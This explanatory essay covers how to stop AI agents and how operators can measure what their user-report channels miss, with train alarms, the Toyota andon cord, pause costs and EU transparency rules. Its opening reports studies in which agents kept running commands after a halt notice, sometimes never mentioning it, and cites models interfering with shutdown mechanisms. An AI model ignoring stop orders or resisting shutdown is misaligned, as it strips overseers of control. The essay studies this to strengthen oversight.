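Some models keep working after a clear order to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory and workload, then sent a halt notice after their first or second command. In all 40 runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the agents kept going, running an average of about two and a half more commands, most of the remaining work.

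In half of those runs, the notice appeared in the output of a command, and the agent never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and all 20 agents acknowledged it. But they tended to finish the job before mentioning the halt, so making the stop message more noticeable did not make these models obey it.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, stopping in 16 of 20 runs even though the notice was in the command output. All three models are well behind the best current ones, which may behave differently. The job was also harmless, and a model might take a halt notice more seriously if it were deleting something. Munirathinam cites a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials to finish a task.

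*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents that work on websites while the user adds to, revises or takes back part of the request. Strong models still struggle with such interruptions, according to Munirathinam, so an operator can't assume that an agent will correctly interpret "not that one, the other one".

Munirathinam then moved the stop into the software that runs the agent. A small program read every result before the model did and ended the run when it found the halt notice's marker. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and never stopped a run by mistake. Without the program, only 28 of 120 runs (23%) stopped when the same models received the notice, and 20 of those were Gemini's. The perfect score doesn't measure anything about the models, because the program always ends a run when it sees the marker. A panicked user's message contains no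 such marker, so a button is more reliable than a typed order.

### A stop outside the model

A language model only produces text. A program around it, often called a *harness*, reads that text, carries out the actions it specifies and sends back the results. A stop order typed into the chat normally reaches the model as more text. The model may give its task more weight than the order, or the order may arrive only after a long command has finished. The harness can stop the agent whatever the model writes next, but it has to do three things.

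A stop has to end everything the agent has started. According to Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), this means that no new action or request to the model may begin, helper agents must stop, and any open permission box must close, since a late click on "Allow" could set off the step the user meant to prevent. Joshi tested a stop on his own harness during a command that took 30 seconds. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, so a user would stop watching, but the command ran to the end and made its change in all three trials. In OpenClaw, stopping a background process depends on the model, because the user has to ask the agent to do it, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

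Second, the operator has to withdraw the agent's permissions. An agent uses logins and keys to access a mailbox, a payment card or a database. If a background job keeps running after the stop, cancelling those keys prevents it from doing more. The software that cleans up afterwards needs its own keys, or the user may be unable to cancel a half-finished payment.

Third, the operator must handle actions already under way, because stopping the agent does not recall an email or a bank transfer. The operator can hold each email for 30 seconds before sending it, so that a stop request can still cancel it. The screen should list which actions finished, which the harness cancelled and which have an unknown outcome. Joshi recommends telling the model about unknown outcomes too, so that it checks whether a bill was paid before trying to pay it again.

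A request to stop the system depends on somebody noticing the problem. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) also tests controls that need no request, including a spending limit and a *pattern breaker*, which stops an agent caught in a loop. If Yue's harness had required her approval after every 20 deletions, the agent would have deleted at most 20 emails before it had to wait, regardless of what was still in the model's context.

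An outsider has no access to the harness. Munirathinam also tested notices that asked AI agents not to use a server. Four leading models withdrew in 82.5% of runs, but in a smaller test GPT-4o went ahead in four out of five runs when its instructions said that the owner had authorised the job. An outsider therefore needs a stop that the agent's operator enforces. Every email or call from an agent could include a link or number that the recipient can use to block further contact. The recipient would not have to prove anything, because the block affects only the agent's contact with them. A stranger who wants the clinic's agent switched off entirely has to show why, because patients would miss their appointments.

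### Train alarms

A train passenger who pulls the alarm can delay hundreds of other people. On France's regional trains, the train brakes immediately and staff then find out what is wrong, according to SNCF's *Train alarm system*. Trains behind it have to stop too, and the interruption lasts at least ten minutes. If three trains with 300 passengers each stop for ten minutes, passengers lose a total of 150 hours.

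Stopping can also be dangerous. When a train halts between stations, some passengers may lose patience and walk along the track, according to *Summary of Learning 4* (2020) from the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. It may be safer for a burning train to reach the next station than to stop in a tunnel. Engineers have therefore changed many train alarms so that pulling one alerts the driver, who can choose where to stop.

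Under the European Union (2025) rules, if the train is at a platform or just leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes at once, and the driver can't release them until the train has stopped. This makes sense because a passenger may be caught in a door and help is close by. Anywhere else, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm and can then continue to a safe place. If the driver doesn't respond, the train brakes automatically, although the driver can still override the brakes. If the alarm system is out of order, pulling the alarm applies the brakes directly.

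RAIL (2024) describes an incident at Clapham Common on the London Underground, where smoke entered a carriage as a train was leaving and somebody pulled the alarm. The train stopped with two carriages in the tunnel and the others beside the platform, but the doors stayed shut. Nearly 100 passengers climbed out through windows and the doors between carriages. Station staff didn't start opening the doors for almost five minutes. The train had stopped in nearly the best place, but nobody had opened the doors promptly. An AI agent that stops instantly but doesn't list what it has done leaves its user in a similar position.

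French law punishes people who pull a train's alarm without a "plausible motive", and those who mean to hinder the train face up to six months in prison and a €3,750 fine. A passenger who smells burning has a plausible motive even if there turns out to be no fire, so the law targets hoaxes rather than mistakes.

### The Andon cord

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can call for a halt by pulling a cord, which lights up a board called the *andon*. Jeffrey Liker describes the procedure in *The Toyota Way* (2004). When a worker notices a badly fitted part and pulls the cord, a yellow light comes on while the line keeps moving. A team leader then has until the car reaches the next workstation, about 15 to 30 seconds, to fix the problem or cancel the call. Otherwise, the light turns red and that segment of the line stops. Several cars wait between segments, so the rest of the factory can usually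 keep working for some minutes.

Pulling the cord calls for help first and stops the line only if the help doesn't arrive or can't solve the problem in time. The same approach works well for an agent that many people in an organisation share. Suppose an office worker thinks her firm's agent is sending wrong invoices. The agent sends ten invoices a minute, each wrong one takes six minutes to correct, and 200 colleagues are using the agent for other work. A supervisor can look at it within two minutes.

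- If the agent keeps running and she is right, it sends 20 more wrong invoices, which take two hours to correct.
- If the agent stops immediately and she is wrong, 200 people lose two minutes each, or 6.7 hours in total.

Under the threshold rule, stopping everything immediately is better only if she is more than 77% likely to be right. The agent could instead hold the invoices and carry on with everything else. Sending an invoice two minutes late hurts almost nobody, so one worried employee is enough reason to hold it. If the supervisor doesn't respond, the invoices stay on hold.

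Unlike a chatbot company, Toyota knows and trains everyone who can pull the cord, and the team leader can walk over and look at the car. An AI company could give its own reviewers a similar power to stop the system. A reviewer who reads three complaints about the same wrong insulin dose could immediately block answers on that subject, and a colleague with more authority would then have a few minutes to decide whether to keep the block.

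### Stopping everyone

Suppose 10 million people are using a chatbot when a user asks the company to pause it for all of them. A five-minute pause costs

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{5}{60} \approx 833{,}000 \text{ user-hours}$$

That is about as much time as 400 full-time employees work in a year. A pause would also interrupt people who were talking to the chatbot about suicide, and stop every agent in the middle of its task. The pauses could easily become continuous. A week contains 2,016 five-minute periods, so if 4% of the running example's 51,700 filtered reports each triggered a pause, there would be enough to fill the week.

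To compare a pause with the harm it might prevent, suppose that an hour of lost use is worth $1 to the average user, and that a real fault would do $10 million of harm in the five minutes that staff need to check it. The operator can choose how much to pause:

| Measure, for five minutes | Users affected | Cost if nothing is wrong | Chance of a real fault needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause everything | 10,000,000 | $833,000 | 7.7% |
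| Hold only irreversible actions | 200,000 | $16,700 | 0.17% |
| Hold those actions only in the newest version | 20,000 | $1,670 | 0.02% |

A single report that passes the filter has a 3.5% chance of being genuine. That is too low to justify pausing everything, but about 20 times the minimum chance that justifies holding irreversible actions, such as payments, sent messages and permanent deletions. During the hold, agents can still write drafts and move files to a folder where users can recover them.

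A partial measure helps only if it covers the fault. Holding payments would not stop a chatbot from recommending a lethal dose of insulin, but the operator could replace its answers about insulin doses with advice to phone a pharmacist. Replika's developers did something similar when they restricted its sexual features and left the rest of the chatbot running. Even narrow changes can hurt people. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which users became distressed after the chatbot's behaviour changed.

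**A short halt should end automatically unless a person on duty confirms it.** If staff forgot about the hold on irreversible actions for an eight-hour night, and it affected 200,000 users throughout, it would disrupt 1.6 million user-hours, nearly twice as many as pausing everything for five minutes. Trains follow the opposite rule and stop when the driver doesn't respond. The difference is reasonable because an unresponsive driver may have collapsed, while an unresponsive reviewer is probably reading something else.

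If a halt expires automatically, a dangerous system could restart because nobody was awake to read the request. The operator should therefore treat an unanswered request differently from one that a person has rejected. If nobody answers, the software should extend the hold on irreversible actions once and call someone more senior. If a person has checked and found nothing wrong, further requests about the same fault should require new evidence. Otherwise, one user could renew the halt every five minutes. When the danger is severe enough, such as when an agent controls physical equipment, the halt should stay in place until somebody ends it, as on a train.

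**Several requesters.** The operator can also wait for more requests before it takes a wider measure. Suppose that each additional independent requester multiplies the odds of a real fault by five. If one filtered report puts the probability of a fault at 3.5%, a second raises it to 15% and a third to 47%. Two reports would be enough to justify pausing everything in the example above, provided that they come from separate people and not linked accounts. A report of a wrong dose from a hospital's poisons unit might count for more than either of them.

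If an agent is wiping one company's database, the company may be the only witness, so it should be able to stop its own agent without confirmation from other users. Waiting for more people to request a halt is reasonable only when the halt would stop everyone's agents.

When the father of a 12-year-old asks a company to switch off a chatbot character, the company can give him most of what he needs immediately by blocking the character on his son's account. A reviewer can read the conversation within minutes. If the character encouraged the boy to hurt himself, the reviewer can block it for every user under 18 for an hour while colleagues send the same messages to a private copy to see whether it answers other children the same way. If it does, they switch it off for everyone until they have fixed it. If the conversation contains only a crude joke, the character stays available to others,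 and the company tells the father why.

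## How to find out what the channel is missing

An operator can measure how many of the reports it passes to reviewers are genuine, because somebody reads every one. Misses are much harder to count. In the running example, nobody reads the 948,300 reports a week that the filter sets aside. If one of them described a real overdose, the company would probably never know unless the sender complained or the case reached the news. It also has no record of a report that a frightened pupil decided not to send.

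Accuracy, the usual headline figure, doesn't show how many genuine reports a filter misses. The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but the share of decisions that are right is uninformative when genuine reports are rare. In the running example, a program that set aside every report would score 99.8%, while the filter scores 95%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that the law should instead take "accuracy" to mean precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). They warn that a company left to choose its own measure could pick the most flattering one.

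### Reading a sample of the dismissed reports

Reading a random sample of the reports that the filter set aside gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Only 200 of the 948,300 are genuine, so a sample of 10,000 should contain about two. If reviewers find two, the best estimate is 190 misses a week, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 685. In one week out of eight, the sample would contain no genuine reports.

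Most filters give each report a score and set aside those below a cut-off. The genuine reports they wrongly reject tend to have scores just below it, so the operator should sample more heavily there. In this example, with invented numbers, 180 of the 200 are in the 48,300 reports nearest the cut-off:

| | Just below the cut-off | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Reports set aside | 48,300 | 900,000 |
| Genuine reports among them | 180 | 20 |
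| Reports that reviewers sample | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reports that each sampled one represents | 9.7 | 180 |
| Genuine reports the sample should contain | 19 | 0.1 |

The weights in the fourth row correct for the uneven sampling. If reviewers find 19 genuine reports near the cut-off and none in the rest, the estimate is 19 × 9.66, or about 184 misses. This method's typical error is about 72 reports, compared with 137 for a simple random sample of the same size. Reviewers would have to read about 35,000 reports to do as well with a simple sample. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of sampling makes estimating recall much less work, and they tried it on part of Reddit.

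The large pile remains the weak point. Finding no genuine reports in a sample of 5,000 is consistent with as many as 540 among the 900,000. If ten weeks of such samples contained none, that limit would drop to 54 a week.

Reading 10,000 reports a week takes 25 full-time staff, which is a lot for a measurement. But the sample near the cut-off also recovers about 19 genuine reports a week, at about 27 hours of reading each. Reading the whole pile would take 474 hours for each genuine report recovered.

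If an operator skips the reading and adds up the filter's own probabilities, the sum could be badly wrong. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that many neural networks produce poorly calibrated probabilities, particularly for rare categories. A language model could do the reading instead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which software scores guide the sampling and a language model labels the sample, which gives daily estimates of how much content breaks the rules.

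Small labelling errors greatly distort the estimate when genuine reports are this rare. If the model labelled one in every 1,000 false reports genuine, it would mislabel five in the sample of 5,000 from the large pile. At a weight of 180 each, those five would add 900 misses to the estimate. People should therefore check every report that the model labels genuine, and the operator should test separately how many genuine reports the model overlooks.

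### Test reports sent through the front door

Planted cases in the review queue can show whether reviewers wrongly close genuine reports, which sampling can't. But planted cases skip the form and the filter. To test the whole channel, an outside auditor can send invented reports through the public form, as a user would.

Suppose the auditor sends 300 realistic threats over three months. The filter forwards 270 to reviewers, who recognise 216. The channel catches 72%, give or take about five percentage points. The operator also learns that its reviewers missed 54 and its filter 30, so a better filter would solve the smaller problem. CCDH's 20 reports to OpenAI were a small test of this kind, but the campaigners could see only whether anyone replied.

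The result depends on how well the auditor imitates real people. Professional testers tend to write clear sentences, while a terrified teenager may write four words with no punctuation. The auditor could model the tests on real past reports with the names changed. Some of these should be genuine reports that reviewers found among the dismissed ones, because tests based only on reports the operator caught would make the channel look better than it is.

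### Cases that somebody else found

Police and hospitals learn of some cases independently of the company. Checking how many of those cases were also reported to the company gives an estimate of the share its channel misses. Suppose hospitals treat 40 people in a year who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice, and the company had received reports on 12 of those conversations, or 30%. With so few cases, the true share reported could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Hospitals can't simply hand over patients' names, so an independent research body would have to match the records and return only the totals.

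Records of completed attacks are misleading as a measure of what the channel misses. If people plan 100 attacks, the channel catches 60 and the police stop all 60, the list of completed attacks will contain only the 40 that the channel missed. Anyone who checked that list against the channel's reports would conclude that the channel had caught nothing. The police should instead list the credible threats they heard about from somebody other than the company, such as a neighbour, whether or not they stopped the attack.

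OpenAI could start with records it already has. It says government agencies sent it 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Some of the emergencies may be missing-person cases in which the user told ChatGPT nothing relevant. In the other emergencies, the company could count how many of the users it already knew about from its software or a user's report.

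### Two channels that overlap

An operator with two separate ways of finding cases can estimate the total, including the cases that neither found. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The formula is:

$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{cases found by A} \times \text{cases found by B}}{\text{cases found by both}}$$

Suppose that in one month users report 120 genuine threats, the company's software detects 200, and 40 appear on both lists. Users reported 40 of the software's 200 cases, or 20%. If they report 20% of all threats, their 120 reports mean there were about 600 in total. The two channels found 280 different cases, so both would have missed about 320.

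This works only if the channels are independent, and they usually aren't, because an explicit threat is easy for both a friend and a program to spot. Suppose there were 200 explicit threats, of which users report 30% and the software detects 60%, and 1,200 veiled ones, of which users report one in 20 and the software detects one in 15. The counts would again be 120, 200 and 40, but the true total would be 1,400. When both channels tend to catch the same obvious cases, the operator should treat the estimate as a minimum.

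The estimate can also be too high if the software works only in English and most reports come from people who write in other languages, because the overlap will then be small.

### Asking people who stayed silent

The channel's remaining losses are problems that people saw but never reported, and the only way to learn about them is to ask users. The US crime survey that Golestani used to study nuisance ordinances asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them, and in 2023 it found that the police had heard about fewer than half of violent crimes.

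An operator could ask 20,000 randomly chosen users whether they had seen anything in the past month that seemed to put someone in danger, and whether they had reported it. Suppose 200 had seen something and 30 of them had reported it. Then only 15% of the people who noticed a possible danger would have told the company. The operator could ask the other 170 whether they couldn't find the button, expected to be ignored or feared what would happen next.

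But rare answers are unreliable. If one respondent in 200 ticks "yes" carelessly or as a joke, that accounts for 100 of the 200 "yes" answers, and the real share who reported is closer to 30%. Asking people to describe what they saw would remove many of these false answers. The people most afraid of the company are also unlikely to answer its questions, so an outside polling firm should run the survey. Running it before and after the company introduces a deterrent would directly measure how much the deterrent suppresses reporting.

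### What Anthropic's appeals can show

Appeals are one existing measure. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but the share of all bans that were wrong may be different.

Only 3.5% of banned users appealed, and they are not a random sample. A spammer with 500 accounts will usually open another one rather than appeal, while a student who has lost her coursework has a strong reason to appeal. If every wrongly banned person appealed, the figures imply 42,000 wrong bans, or 0.4% of the total. If wrongly banned people were ten times as likely to appeal as correctly banned people, the number is about 133,000, or 1.2%. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, it is 1.2 million.

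Even these estimates assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. Some appeals may also concern bans from before January, and the company may have restored some accounts as a second chance.

Anthropic could settle most of this by having people reread a random sample of 2,000 bans that nobody appealed, which would take about 200 hours. If 1% of the bans were wrong, they would find about 20. The sample can be small because wrong bans, even at 1%, are far more common than genuine reports are among dismissed reports.

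Appeals against bans also reveal only wrongful bans, because they come from people the company punished. To learn about dangerous users it left alone, an operator has to count complaints from people whose reports led to nothing, and Anthropic's page doesn't give that number.

### The right to complain under Article 20

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people challenge their decisions for at least six months. Users can complain if the platform has removed a post or closed an account, and so can people whose notices it decided not to act on. The complaint system must be easy to use, and the platform can't leave decisions on complaints to software alone. It must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

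Complaints from people who sent reports are a very efficient way to find genuine reports that were dismissed. Suppose the operator in the running example tells every sender its decision. If 30% of the senders of the 200 dismissed genuine reports complain, and 1% of the other senders do, about 9,500 complaints arrive, 60 of them about genuine reports. Reviewers would spend about 16 hours for each genuine report they recovered.

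Article 20, like Article 22, applies to online platforms, but the EU has designated ChatGPT a search engine. OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. But a mother whose report about a private ChatGPT answer led to no action probably has no legal right to a second review, though OpenAI could offer her one anyway.

Platforms that clearly fall under Article 20 often do badly in audits. According to the consultancy KPMG, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others in their 2024/25 reviews, and Article 20 had some of the worst results.

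People who are still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. More than 3,300 were within its remit, and it decided about 1,500. An outside body could show whether a company rejects too many complaints, but only if it sees the disputed material. The centre said that YouTube had sent it none, so it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube cases.

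### What an operator should publish

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the common template for transparency reports under the Digital Services Act. The template includes several figures that readers need to judge a reporting channel, but not the ones that best show what the channel misses.

| Figure | What it tells readers | In the EU template? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, by type of harm | How much the operator has to handle | Yes, for illegal content |
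| Time to a decision, including the slowest tenth | How long people in danger may wait | Median only |
| Precision and estimated sensitivity of the filter, with margins of error | How many genuine reports get through | Only for software that moderates content |
| Share of test reports that the whole channel caught | How well the filter and reviewers work together | No |
| Complaints and reversals, split between punished users and people who sent reports | How often each kind of decision was wrong | Yes |
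| Police referrals, and cases studied in depth but not referred | How selective the operator is | No |
| Share of people who saw a danger and reported it | How many genuine reports never arrive | No |

OpenAI has not committed to any of these figures for its first Community Safety Report. It has promised to cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and changes to its policies. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing account bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or referrals by country. OpenAI could keep every promise it has made and still leave readers unable to tell whether it misses 10% or 90% of genuine threats.

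EU law requires very large services to report every six months, within two months of the end of each period. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, these duties will cover ChatGPT's search function, but it is less clear how far they apply to ordinary chats.

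A common report format makes it much easier to compare services. Kieran Maynard's public dashboard combines the reports of 33 services for the second half of 2025 and covers appeals, precision and recall.

### How published figures can be misused

Publishing details about the channel can help people abuse or avoid it. If an operator announced that it reviews any post with 50 reports, someone organising a false-reporting campaign would know how many accounts to recruit. If it published the phrases that raise a report's priority, people would soon use them in complaints about rude answers. Overall figures are much safer, because knowing that the channel catches 90% of threats is little help to someone planning an attack unless they also know which 10% it misses.

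Breakdowns by language are a harder case. If an operator reported that it catches 90% of threats in English but 40% in Danish, someone might switch to Danish to avoid detection. But Danish users need to know that they are less well protected, and embarrassment may persuade the company to hire more Danish speakers. EU rules require very large services to break down the accuracy of their software by language. An operator can reduce the risk by publishing several months late, so that it has time to close gaps first, and by giving cut-offs and phrase lists only to auditors.

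People can also be identified from small counts. If an operator reported one police referral in Luxembourg in a quarter, the person's neighbours might guess who it was, so operators should combine the figures for small countries.

Operators can game the figures too. An operator judged only on precision could introduce a deterrent like the one in the earlier example, which improved precision but more than tripled the missed cases. One judged on median response time could close thousands of accidental reports within seconds and leave reports of threats waiting for days. One judged on the share of appeals that succeed could reject more of them. Auditors should therefore choose the samples and send the test reports themselves, and the operator should publish its estimate of missed cases whenever it reports precision.
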